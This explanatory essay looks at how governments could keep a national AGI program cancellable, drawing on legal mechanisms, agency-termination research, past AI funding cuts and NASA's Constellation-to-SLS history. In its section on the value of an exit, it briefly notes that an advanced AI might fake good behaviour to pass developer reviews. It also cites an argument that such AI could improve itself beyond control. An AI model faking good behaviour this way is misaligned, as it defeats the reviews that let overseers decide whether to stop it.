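# Keeping national AI programs cancellable: sunset clauses, milestone reviews and termination triggers

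## What does it mean for a national AI program to be cancellable?

A national AI program is a large AI development effort that a government directs or funds, whoever does the technical work. It is cancellable if a later government can stop it lawfully, at a cost that government will accept, and without the program returning under another name. The tools for making a program cancellable are older than AI. Legislatures write laws that expire on a set date, agencies review big projects before each new stage of spending, and procurement contracts usually let the state end the work early.

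The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a clear proposal for a program of this kind. It urges Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at all mental work. Congress created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security side of economic relations with China. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, and they listed this recommendation among the ten they considered most important, out of 32.

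The recommendation came with two measures. The executive branch would get broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, along with the money to pay them. The secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX rating", the top priority under the rules for defense orders, so suppliers would have to fill the program's orders before almost all others. Both measures are meant to speed up the program, but they would also make it harder to cancel. Multiyear contracts commit the government beyond the current year's budget, and suppliers that have built capacity for priority orders will want the orders to continue. The recommendation contains no end date, scheduled review or condition for stopping.

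The recommendation is also only advice, and Congress often does not act on what the commission recommends, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. But the idea did have a receptive audience. Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration intended to regulate the AI industry much.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists three forms a national program could take. The government could nationalize AI companies, build its own project, or partner with private firms. The paper adds that a partnership might later become fully nationalized. The form matters a good deal for cancellation because a government can close its own laboratory, but when it leaves a partnership, the companies may still have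 the staff, data centers and model weights (the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model).

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, put the annual cost of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program at about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product each, or roughly $100 billion today. They prefer a public, civilian program like Apollo, with money for schools, small businesses, energy and safety research, because they think secrecy and military control would destroy public trust. The openness of such a program would let more outsiders notice a reason to stop it, but its broad funding would also pay more people who would defend it.

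### What would count as AGI

The only natural stopping point for a program with a goal and no end date is reaching the goal, so the definition of the goal matters. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different standards, because a system could equal a competent professional in every field and still be worse at mathematics than the best living mathematician.

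Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses an economic definition instead: AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant people at any level of expertise. A system that could do everything but cost more to run than a human salary might meet the commission's definition but not this one. Forethought concedes that its bar is much higher than some people's, and its draft treaty would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AI has met it. Because people may disagree about whether a program has reached its goal, agreement that it has finished can't be relied on to end it.

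### Three tests

A program can pass any one of the following tests while failing the others.

The most basic requirement is that some person or body has the legal authority to end the program without the consent of the people who run it. Barnett and Scher treat this as an open problem. They ask what warning signs the leaders of a US project should look for, who should have authority over a decision to change course, and how to give those leaders a reason to change course when they may have to surrender their own power. Both think such a project is too dangerous to begin and want a worldwide halt, but a supporter of the project would need answers to the same questions.

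Whether a program is cancellable also depends on whether the government will accept the consequences of stopping it. Some are financial, such as money owed to contractors. The political consequences are harder to budget for, and include lost jobs, angry legislators, an admission that earlier spending was a mistake, and the fear of handing a lead to a rival. They may keep a president from ending a program even when the right to do so is undisputed.

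The last test is whether the program stays stopped. A cancelled program can be reconstituted, meaning that its contracts, staff or hardware return under a new name. AI seems more exposed to this than most technologies, because anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them like any other file. Forethought proposes data centers with kill switches that the leaders of every founding country could access. Such a switch would halt the computers, but the contracts, the staff and any copies of the weights would remain.

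### How a US program begins and ends

In the United States a program can rest on up to four legal supports, each with its own way of ending.

1. An executive order. The president tells agencies to start work with the powers and money they already have. The Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's program of AI for science, began this way in November 2025. A later president can revoke the order by signing another.
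2. An authorization. This is the statute that permits a program, sets its purpose and often suggests how much it may cost. It ends when Congress repeals it, or on an expiry date if Congress wrote one in.
3. An appropriation. This is the separate statute that gives the program money, usually for one year, though Congress can make funds available for several years or with no time limit. It ends when the money runs out or Congress takes it back.
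4. A contract. An agency commits the money to a firm, which hires people and orders equipment. The government can normally end a contract early for its own convenience, at the price of its termination liability, which is what it then owes the contractor.

A program can continue after losing one of its sources of support. Congress regularly appropriates money for programs whose authorization has expired, so an expiry date only in the authorization may change little. The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 also limits a president's power to stop a program by withholding money that Congress has appropriated for it.

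A newly elected government may gain only some of these powers, as the US elections of November 2026 show. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House, against 173, and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. If Democrats wanted to end an AI program that the president supports, they could not revoke an executive order themselves. They could pass a bill to end the program, but the president could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes.

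Refusing money is easier because either chamber can block an appropriation. But a program's money usually sits inside a large bill that pays for much else, and when Congress misses its deadline, it tends to pass a stopgap that keeps existing programs going at about their old rate. The default if nobody acts therefore depends on the type of legal support. An executive order stays in force until a president revokes it, while an annual appropriation runs out unless Congress renews it, which it usually does.

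### Why programs harden

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying difficulty, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive. Making a program cancellable applies his advice to worry less about forecasting, prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, and look hard for signs of error after making them.

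With AGI, the dilemma may be worse than Collingridge supposed. Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, called the commission's proposal a "suicide race". Tegmark, who is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that a system better than people at all thinking would also be better at AI research, and so could improve itself faster than anyone could control it. If he is right, late correction would be impossible rather than expensive, and any exit would have to come before that point. He is much more certain of the outcome than a short statement can justify, but a planner who thinks his argument has even a modest chance of being right has a reason to place the exits early.

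The people who start a program also become worse judges of it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students played an executive dividing research money between two parts of a company. When the chosen division did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the choice. A role-play with students is limited evidence, but it suggests that a later government may find it easier to stop a program than the government that began it, at least as far as pride is concerned.

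A later government inherits a constituency that wants the program to continue. Spending of $100 billion a year comes to about $300 per US resident, which few people would organize to get back. But the program may be the largest source of income for a contractor or a town with a new data center. These beneficiaries know who they are and have a strong reason to lobby. Agencies that have come to rely on the program's models would probably join them.

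Racing also makes a program harder to cancel. Barnett and Scher expect an AGI project to be under military and commercial pressure to move quickly, and they argue that noticing and solving problems both require moving slowly. A project in a hurry would then have too little evidence for stopping, as well as too little willingness to stop.

### What an exit is worth

In an invented example, a program costs 20 now and 80 later. Completing it brings a benefit of 200 with probability 0.7 and a loss of 400 with probability 0.3. After spending the 20 but before spending the 80, the government learns from a review which outcome it will be.

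If the government has no way out, it pays both sums and takes what comes:

−20 − 80 + (0.7 × 200) − (0.3 × 400) = −80

With a reliable exit, it spends the further 80 only when the review is favorable:

−20 + 0.7 × (200 − 80) = +64

Now suppose that the government uses the exit only half the times it should, because of lobbying or fear of a rival. In the other half of the bad cases it spends the 80 and suffers the loss of 400:

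−20 + 0.7 × (200 − 80) + 0.3 × 0.5 × (−80 − 400) = −8

So the program is worth starting only if the government would cancel it in more than about 56 percent of the cases that call for cancellation.

The review and the power to stop are useful only together. A government that reviews the program but cannot stop it still expects to lose 80. Without a review, even a government that can stop would expect a loss on the second payment, so its best course is not to begin.

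In the example, an expensive exit also does less damage than an unreliable one. If the government has to pay contractors 50 to stop, the expected value falls only from 64 to 49. But a large bill can make a government reluctant to stop at all, and it was the failure to stop that gave the program a negative expected value.

All this assumes a perfect review, and no real review would be perfect. If it wrongly failed a good program one time in five and wrongly passed a bad one equally often, the value with a reliable exit would drop from 64 to about 18. Passing a bad program is the more harmful error, and Barnett and Scher give a reason to expect it: an advanced AI system might fake good behavior so convincingly that its developers would not know they had built something dangerous. The example also assumes that stopping the program prevents the whole loss, which would be false if another country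 or a private company finished the same work.

Even with those allowances, the ability to stop can be worth a lot. A Forethought proposal for several democracies to build AGI together suggests that the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The proposal would accept AGI arriving sooner in exchange for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start.

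### Which device serves which test

The table matches each device to the tests that it would serve if it worked as its drafters intended.

| Device | What it is | Legal power to stop | Bearable cost | Staying stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | A provision that ends a law, power or body on a set date unless the legislature renews it | Yes | No | Only if no other law or order keeps the program going |
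| Milestone review | A scheduled decision on whether a program may go on to its next stage | Yes, if the next stage's money depends on it | Yes, if it comes before the heavy spending | No |
| Funding rules | Limits on how far ahead a program may commit money | Yes | Yes | Only if they also bar money for a successor |
| Limit on contractor concentration | A cap on how far a program depends on a few firms | No | Yes | Partly |
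| Termination trigger | A finding, defined in advance, that stops a program or forces a decision on stopping it; it takes effect when a certifier, a designated person or body, formally makes the finding | Yes | No | Only if a restart needs a new finding |
| Off-ramp | A way of stopping or shrinking a program that the government plans and pays for in advance | No | Yes | Partly |
| Rules for assets | Instructions for the chips, model weights and sites after cancellation | No | Partly | Yes |

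## How often do governments end programs, and what ends them?

The hypothetical program in the last section was worth starting only if the government would cancel it in more than about 56 percent of the cases where it should. Nobody has measured that share for real programs, because nobody keeps a list of the ones that should have ended. But political scientists have counted how many agencies and programs ended and examined the political conditions at the time.

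### Counting dead agencies

Scholars of American government long assumed that agencies almost never disappear, and Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) seemed to confirm this. Kaufman compared the agencies inside the executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Of the 421 agencies he found in either year, only 27, or about 6 percent, had disappeared by 1973.

This method misses many deaths. Only 175 of the 421 agencies existed in 1923. The other 246 were listed because they existed in 1973, so none of them could have counted as dead. The 27 deaths are 15 percent of the 175, the figure given in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010). A bigger problem is that the method leaves out any agency that both opened and closed between 1923 and 1973. Boin and colleagues traced 63 federal organizations from the first years of Roosevelt's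 New Deal, and 54 percent of them lasted no more than 12 years, so they opened and closed between Kaufman's two dates. Kaufman admitted that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity".

Later researchers used a hazard rate instead, which is the chance that something ends at a given age if it has survived until then. For an agency of age t:

h(t) = the limit, as Δt shrinks to zero, of Pr(ended by t + Δt, given alive at t) / Δt

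With yearly data, the hazard at a given age is the number of agencies that close within the next year divided by the number that reached that age. If 100 agencies reach their fifth birthday and 4 of them close before their sixth, the hazard at age five is 4 percent. Short-lived agencies count for as long as they were open, and an agency still open when the study ends counts as a survivor up to that date.

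Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, applied this method to 426 agencies that the US government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. Lewis gives this share as 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, which is also the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. His main model covers 6,477 agency-years, so on average about 3.9 percent of existing agencies ended each year. The average for Kaufman's 1923 group works out to about 0.3 percent.

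Some of that gap comes from what Kaufman and Lewis counted. Kaufman left out independent agencies, which may be less durable than those inside departments. Lewis also counted an agency as dead if its name, location and functions had all changed, even if its staff kept working. In 1994, Republicans promised to abolish three science agencies in the Interior Department. They closed the Bureau of Mines in about three months, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs. They abolished the National Biological Service as a separate body but moved most of its people and work to the Geological Survey, the third target, which survived. Lewis's 251 deaths include both outright closures and mergers of this kind, and he accepts that an agency's functions usually move elsewhere when it closes.

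Lewis attributes the terminations mainly to politics. An agency's hazard of termination rose by about 67 percent if the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. The hazard roughly doubled when one party held both the presidency and Congress, since an agency then had fewer defenders who could block its closure. It more than tripled when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other.

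The New Deal organizations complicate this account. Boin and colleagues found that a Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of those that died, even though Democrats had created them. Democratic control of the presidency and Congress for more than a decade after the New Deal began must partly explain this. But many of these organizations were also created to deal with an emergency that later ended. The eight relief organizations lasted about eight years on average.

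In Lewis's data, agencies based on a statute were about half as likely to end as those based on executive action. The eight New Deal organizations that began by executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. A national AI program based on an executive order would therefore be easier to end at first, and later giving it a statutory basis would remove some of that advantage.

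*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis 2004) examines when in its life an agency is most likely to be terminated. Anthony Downs had argued that an agency is in most danger when it is new and becomes safer every year as it gains supporters. Carpenter and Lewis instead expected politicians to wait at first, because they learn how an agency is doing mainly from rare public failures, and closing it is expensive and hard to undo. The risk of termination should therefore start low, rise as bad news comes in, and fall for agencies that have gone years without a disaster. The data fit this reasonably well. The risk peaked at around five years, which is a long time to wait for evidence about a technology that changes as quickly as AI. The timing of the peak is uncertain, since one of their models could not distinguish the risk in the fifth year from that in the second, and others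 allowed a peak as late as the twelfth.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were safer when the federal deficit was large. In their model, a deficit $100 billion larger in 1995 dollars was associated with a hazard of termination about a third lower. This is surprising, since governments usually say they close agencies to save money. They suggest that closure costs money before it saves any, because the government has to pay severance, move staff and often win over the agency's supporters in Congress with spending elsewhere. When Republicans wanted to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, Secretary Hazel O'Leary cited an official estimate that an earlier plan to do so would have saved only $3.5 million, the cost of her own office and staff, because nearly everything else would have continued elsewhere in government. If closing a national AI program required new money, it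 could be harder to do during a budget crisis.

### Programs are harder to kill than agencies

Program terminations are a better guide to cancellability than agency closures, because an agency can close while its work continues elsewhere. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell 2010) tracked 2,059 federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003. Of these, 197, or just under 10 percent, were terminated, but many of the programs were still young when the data ended. Adjusting for that, a program had about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years and about a 15 percent chance of ending within twenty. These figures imply that the risk fell to roughly 0.6 percent a year in the second decade.

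Congress restructured programs much more often than it ended them. *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, a University of Chicago news article about the research, reports that a program in its first decade had a 4 to 5 percent chance each year of dying or changing substantially. For every program that died, then, three or four others were restructured. A government that dislikes an inherited AI program may be more likely to rename it, merge it or give it a new mission than to stop it. Some of those changes would reduce the danger that worried the government, but others would leave the same people training the same models.

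Party turnover also mattered. More programs ended in the first year of the Reagan administration and again after Republicans took Congress in the 1990s. When the party that had held the majority lost an average of 10 percent of its seats, spending on programs fell by about 4 percent. Programs were most at risk when the new Congress was ideologically far from the one that had created them. This risk faded after about ten years. Howell attributes this to interest groups and government officials having had time to build defenses.

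Programs that began with more money were less likely to end, so 1 percent a year looks high as a starting estimate of the chance that a program that might cost $100 billion a year will end. Very large projects do sometimes end, as when Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator, in 1993, or when the Obama administration cancelled NASA's Constellation moon program in 2010.

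Party turnover may also be less likely to end AI programs than other programs. Turnover ends programs by bringing their opponents to power, but Axios found a broad desire in both American parties to beat China at AI. If the incoming party wants the program as much as the outgoing one did, an election is unlikely to end it.

Poor performance is a weaker reason for ending programs than one might hope. In *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, Kasdin and McCann (2022) surveyed current and former budget officials and congressional staff, then examined federal budget data. The president's budget request and changes in party control of Congress both affected which programs ended. Scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, which the George W. Bush administration used to grade programs on their management and results, did not seem to make a difference. The scores may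 have measured performance poorly, so this doesn't prove that politicians ignore evidence. But it suggests that publishing a bad grade for an AI program would achieve little unless someone with power over its funding already wanted to act.

### Weapons that never arrived

Berry, Burden and Howell excluded defense procurement, which is probably the closest match for a secretive, expensive AI program carried out by a few large contractors. The best figures for defense procurement come from the Decker-Wagner review, which the secretary of the Army ordered in 2010. Its report, the U.S. Army's *Army Strong* (2011), lists 22 major programs that the Army ended before completion, seven from 1990 to 2000 and 15 from 2001 to 2010.

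The Army had spent more than $1 billion every year since 1996 on programs it later cancelled. From 2004 the figure was between $3.3 billion and $3.8 billion a year, or 35 to 42 percent of its budget for developing and testing new equipment. Much of this went to Future Combat Systems, a family of networked vehicles, but even without it, cancelled programs took about a quarter of the budget. *Rapid Fire 2011-07-22* (2011), from the trade publication Defense Industry Daily, gives a total of $32 billion since 1995, which is consistent with the annual figures.

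In his budget requests for 2010 and 2011, the secretary of defense also proposed ending all or part of at least half a dozen major programs, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency.

A hazard rate can't be calculated from these numbers because they leave out how many programs survived. They show that a military can cancel expensive work that large contractors want to continue, but the Army had already spent most of the money when it cancelled these programs. The reviewers blamed unrealistic budgets, immature technology, requirements that kept growing, and cost overruns. The overruns led the Army to buy fewer units, which raised the price of each one and lost the program its supporters. Only a few programs ended because the threat had changed.

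The military need behind a weapons program often outlasts the program. The Army dropped the Future Combat Systems vehicles in 2009, but within a year it was asking firms to bid on a new one, the Ground Combat Vehicle, which it cancelled in 2014. The Decker-Wagner review persuaded the Army that it needed to change how it buys equipment, and the Army decided to adopt most of the panel's recommendations (Lopez, 2011, *Army to implement 63 Decker-Wagner acquisition recommendations*).

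### How earlier government AI efforts ended

Governments have paid for AI research since the 1950s and have lost patience with it several times.

The first big program to be cut was machine translation in the United States. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation funded it, mainly to read Russian. In 1964 they had the National Academy of Sciences convene the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs. The committee studied the cost and supply of human translators and had readers score human and machine translations of the same Russian text. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), found no shortage of translators and no prospect of useful machine translation any time soon. It recommended supporting research on language and better tools for human translators instead.

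The agencies largely withdrew their money. The historian John Hutchins, in *ALPAC: The (In)famous Report* (1996), wrote that the committee brought American research on machine translation virtually to an end for more than a decade. He thought the committee was right about the systems of the day but too narrow, because it considered only what US government agencies needed. The work did return, with the Air Force using a translation system called Systran by 1970 and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funding new translation research in the early 1990s.

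In Britain, AI research lost support largely because of one man's opinion. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI because he was an outsider with no stake in it. He read the literature, consulted researchers and gave his personal judgment in *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1973). He saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but not in the attempt to link the two by building general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast that methods that work on toy problems fail on real ones. The council cut its support, and AI research shrank to a few universities.

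Ten years later, in 1983, the British government launched the Alvey Programme, a £350 million partnership with industry that funded AI again under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The government's main motive was fear of Japan, whose trade ministry had announced a plan to build a new kind of computer that could reason.

The same Japanese plan helped DARPA persuade Congress to fund its Strategic Computing program in 1983. The agency promised a self-driving army vehicle, an AI assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles. In *Strategic Computing* (2002), the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman put the extra spending over ten years at $1 billion. No one formally cancelled the program. In 1987 Jacob Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, concluded that AI was not close to a breakthrough and cut its funding sharply. What remained of the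 program gradually became part of a new one for high-performance computing. The self-driving vehicle disappointed the Army and lost its funding, but DARPA returned to the idea in 2004 with a race for driverless cars across the Mojave Desert.

Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had alarmed other governments, ended roughly on schedule. The trade ministry had planned it in 1982 as a ten-year effort and spent about ¥54 billion (roughly $400 million) on it. The researchers built parallel computers that ran on formal logic, but ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that few companies wanted the special machines. The ministry gave the software away, paid for two more years of work to adapt it to ordinary computers, and in 1992 started another ten-year program, Real World Computing, which moved toward neural networks. The end date stopped the project, but the ministry kept funding ambitious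 AI.

In all four cases, people outside the research groups lost faith in the technology's usefulness. No one stopped a program because it was dangerous. Funding returned when the technology looked more promising or a foreign country seemed to be pulling ahead. The foreign project that seemed threatening in the 1980s later disappointed its own sponsors.

### Stopping something that works

These precedents give little reason to think that a government could stop a program that is meeting its goals. Most cancelled weapons were late, too expensive or unable to do what the Army wanted, and earlier AI programs fell short of their promises. A program approaching AGI would have none of those weaknesses. Its successes would win it supporters, and the same evidence might show both that it was working and that it was dangerous.

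Politicians sometimes close agencies that work. Republicans abolished Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 without a major scandal to prompt them, although many of them resented its move into subjects such as health care. But it was a small advisory office with few outside defenders.

The US biological weapons program is a closer precedent. President Nixon renounced it in 1969, after large field trials had suggested that the weapons would work. His advisers doubted that a country with nuclear weapons gained much from them, and some worried that American research would make it easier for poorer countries to build their own. A government can therefore give up a dangerous technology it has mastered, but this is easier when the technology seems to add little. Supporters of a national AI program believe it would add more than any other weapon or industry. Nixon's decision was also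 not fully carried out. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA officers had kept a small stock of shellfish toxin after he had ordered such stocks destroyed.

Governments also seem to end programs too rarely to make the program in the invented example worth starting. In that example, 30 percent of programs turn out badly, and the government needs to cancel 56 percent of those. About 10 percent of the domestic programs in Berry, Burden and Howell's study ended in their first ten years. If a government cancelled AI programs at that rate, and never cancelled a good one by mistake, it would stop only about a third of the bad ones.

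## Why did NASA's cancelled Constellation program return as the Space Launch System?

Much of Constellation continued after its cancellation, although it is often listed among the very large programs that a government has ended. President Obama proposed cancelling it in 2010, and the name soon disappeared. Its capsule, boosters and most of its main contractors went on to Artemis, NASA's current moon program, and to the Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket Artemis uses. The case shows how Congress can openly rebuild a cancelled program by statute, with almost everyone involved acting lawfully.

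### A program without enough money

NASA began Constellation in November 2005 to replace the space shuttle and return astronauts to the Moon by 2020. The program's four main vehicles were to be the Ares I crew rocket, the much larger Ares V cargo rocket, the Orion capsule and the Altair lunar lander. NASA counted on paying for them with money freed by retiring the shuttle in 2010 and the International Space Station in early 2016.

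The budget soon fell short of the plan. MIT Technology Review (2009) put it at about $80 billion through 2020, $28 billion less than NASA had expected four years earlier. The new Obama administration asked a panel of ten, led by former Lockheed Martin chief Norman Augustine, to review the program. The panel, commonly known as the Augustine Committee, published its report as *Seeking a Human Spaceflight Program Worthy of a Great Nation* (Review of U.S. Human Spaceflight Plans Committee, 2009).

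The committee concluded that human spaceflight was on an "unsustainable trajectory". Ares I and Orion were supposed to carry crews to the space station from 2012. That date had slipped to 2015, and an independent assessment found that a further delay of at least two years was likely, which would have made the vehicles ready only after the station had closed. The committee thought the design was reasonable for the budget NASA had originally expected, and that engineers could solve its technical problems. But it found that sending people beyond low Earth orbit was "not viable" on the 2010 budget, the American Institute of Physics reported.

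The committee's finding did not stop any work by itself, because the White House had asked for options rather than a recommendation and had specified that all work by NASA and its contractors should continue during the review.

On February 1, 2010, Obama proposed cancelling all of Constellation. NASA would pay companies to fly crews to the space station, do research on new technology, and wait until 2015 to begin building a large rocket. Critics in Congress fairly objected to the plan's funding. Staff of the House Science Committee (2010) calculated that it had about as much money for exploration through 2015 as the budget that the Augustine Committee had called not viable. On April 15, Obama himself brought back the first piece of Constellation, a smaller version of Orion that would serve as a lifeboat for the station.

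### Why NASA had to keep paying

In December 2009, before the president acted, Congress put a condition on NASA's appropriation for 2010. The condition, quoted in GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration—Constellation Program and Appropriations Restrictions, Part II* (2010), barred NASA from using the money for the "termination or elimination of any program, project or activity" of Constellation, or to start a replacement, unless a later appropriations act allowed it. In July 2010 Congress also barred NASA from ending Constellation contracts for the government's convenience that year.

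NASA tried to slow Constellation without violating the rider. In June 2010 its administrator, Charles Bolden, told Congress that the agency would "pace, rather than terminate" the work, and would give low priority to hardware that only Constellation could use. Seventeen House members, ten of them from Alabama and Texas, had already asked the GAO whether NASA was breaking the law. The GAO found that it was not. By the end of June NASA had committed 83 percent of the year's exploration money, up from 73 percent at the same point in each of the two previous years, and every part of the program was still receiving some. The president had not formally asked Congress to take the money back, and without such a request NASA could not legally withhold it.

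Bolden's letter also exposed a dispute over termination liability. The contractors estimated that ending their contracts would cost $994 million. NASA pointed to a standard clause that limited what it owed to the money already assigned to each contract, so the companies had to keep enough of that money in reserve to cover termination. Four of the five main contractors told the GAO that NASA had always paid these costs in addition to the assigned money, and they had reserved nothing. When NASA insisted on its reading, the program was left $991 million short of what it needed for the year's planned work, and some contractors cut staff.

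The Orlando Sentinel (2010) reported that unnamed officials accused Michael Griffin, who had run NASA when Constellation began, of ignoring termination liability so that he could spend as much as possible on the program and make it harder to cancel. Griffin had left the agency by then, and there is a simpler explanation. GAO's *NASA Needs to Better Assess Contract Termination Liability Risks* (2011) found that NASA's practice was inconsistent on other projects too. One of its analysts had never seen the agency fund this liability in 20 years. Whatever the motive, nobody had set aside money to end the contracts, which gave Congress an argument for keeping them.

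In October 2010 the president signed an authorization act that replaced Constellation with a new rocket and capsule. But only an appropriations act could lift the rider, and Congress had not passed one. It was funding the government through stopgap laws that kept the previous year's conditions. NASA therefore had to keep paying for the old program and could not formally start the new one.

NASA's inspector general described the result in a January 2011 letter to two senators (NASA OIG, 2011). NASA was spending about $200 million a month on Constellation, and one senior official said it would soon "just be spending money to spend money". By the end of February, the agency expected to have spent up to $215 million since October on work it would otherwise have considered cancelling or cutting back. That figure could pass $575 million by the end of September.

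By those numbers, only about a fifth of the spending was going to work NASA no longer wanted. Managers had directed most of the rest to parts they expected to use again. They planned to pay the rocket company ATK $303 million that year for a solid-fuel booster and Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne $213 million for an engine, while cutting back Boeing's work on the Ares I upper stage. This was a sensible response to a bad rule, but it also meant NASA was paying for pieces of the successor before it had chosen a design. Ending the contracts would have cost about as much as continuing them for five months.

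### How one program became the next

The U.S. Congress wrote the NASA Authorization Act of 2010 so that NASA would develop the new rocket under the old contracts. To limit termination costs and keep important skills, the act required NASA to "extend or modify existing vehicle development and associated contracts" as far as practicable. Other sections required it to use the workforce, factories and components of the shuttle, Orion and Ares I, and to continue developing a crew capsule based on Orion.

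The law also required the rocket to lift 70 to 100 tons at first and 130 tons or more with an upper stage. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report 111-278* (2010) described the likely design: a large central tank, several liquid-fuel engines and at least two solid boosters. NASA could still study alternatives, and it paid for 13 private studies that November, but few designs would have met the law's requirements for lift and reuse.

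The senators noted that NASA had already invested about $9 billion in Constellation, and said that cancelling it outright could cost another $2.5 billion in termination fees, far more than the contractors' own estimate of $994 million. They also feared that a five-year wait would scatter skilled workers whom NASA could not easily rehire. In April 2011 Congress finally passed a full appropriation that freed NASA from the rider and gave at least $1.8 billion to the new rocket.

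Four of the five main Constellation contractors went on to work on SLS or Orion; the exception was Oceaneering, the spacesuit supplier. The table traces the main parts.

| Part | Under Constellation | In SLS and Artemis |
|---|---|---|
| Crew capsule | Orion, from Lockheed Martin | Orion, from Lockheed Martin |
| Solid boosters | One five-segment booster for Ares I, from ATK | Two five-segment boosters from Northrop Grumman, which later bought ATK's rocket business |
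| Main stage | Ares V, still a design | A new stage from Boeing, under a contract that began as the one for the Ares I upper stage |
| Main engines | A different engine, in the Ares V design | The shuttle's RS-25 engines |
| Upper-stage engine | J-2X, from Pratt & Whitney Rocketdyne | NASA tested it, then shelved it |
| Launch tower | Built for Ares I | NASA rebuilt it for SLS |
| Lunar lander | Altair, still a design | Dropped; SpaceX and Blue Origin are building landers |

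The 2010 act ordered NASA to finish the A-3 test stand in Mississippi, which it had begun building for the J-2X engine. NASA finished the stand in 2014 for about $350 million and mothballed it immediately because it had already put the engine on hold.

### The promised rocket and the real one

The act's goal was for the rocket and capsule to be operational by the end of 2016. In September 2011 NASA estimated that the rocket, capsule and ground equipment would cost $18 billion up to a first flight in 2017, including $10 billion for the rocket. SLS first flew in November 2022, without a crew. NASA's inspector general calculated in *NASA's Management of the Space Launch System Booster and Engine Contracts* (2023) that the agency had spent $23.8 billion on the rocket through 2022. Some of that money paid for later rockets, so it is not exactly comparable with the $10 billion estimate.

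The cost of each flight is a bigger problem for NASA than the overrun. In March 2022 the inspector general, Paul Martin, told a House subcommittee that each of the first four Artemis launches would cost $4.1 billion, not counting development, and called this unsustainable. In 2009 the Augustine Committee had expected a shuttle-derived rocket to be cheaper to develop than Ares V but more expensive to keep flying.

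Even the development savings proved doubtful, because reusing existing parts saved less work than Congress had thought. The 2023 audit found about $6 billion of cost growth on the booster and engine contracts, and attributed part of it to the assumption that old components would save time and money. Fitting them into a new rocket was much harder than NASA had expected.

### The second attempt to end it

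In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed retiring SLS and Orion after the third Artemis mission, and called the rocket "grossly expensive and delayed". Two months later Congress passed, and Trump signed, a large budget law with $4.1 billion for the SLS rockets for the fourth and fifth missions. Presidents of both parties had now proposed ending SLS or its predecessor and then signed laws that funded SLS.

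In 2026 the rocket sent the four Artemis II astronauts around the Moon, as its supporters had promised. They were the first people to go there since 1972. According to APR's *Alabama built moon rocket gets kudos from NASA* (2026), NASA had stacked the boosters for Artemis III by the end of September, five months after the crew came home. Artemis III will stay in low Earth orbit, where its crew will practice docking with the commercial landers. Its earliest launch date is June 2027, according to *Ракета для полёта к Луне* (2026) from the Russian technology site iXBT. NASA plans to land people on the Moon with Artemis IV in 2028.

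However, NASA has cancelled parts of the program. Another iXBT article, *NASA отказалось от второй стартовой платформы SLS и меняет ракету* (2026), reports that NASA administrator Jared Isaacman has dropped a larger version of SLS, its new upper stage and a partly assembled second launch platform. NASA plans to adapt an upper stage that already flies on another rocket, and it has given some leftover equipment to Blue Origin.

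Isaacman had a substitute for the upper stage, but he doesn't yet have one for the whole system. In March 2026 NASA asked companies for other ways to reach the Moon, and he said none offered a complete system that could take over in 2028 or 2029. NASA intends to move gradually to commercial transport, and Orion will probably fly into the 2030s, perhaps on other rockets. The lack of a replacement is now one of the best arguments for keeping SLS, and it is partly a result of 15 years of spending on SLS.

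### Was this a failure?

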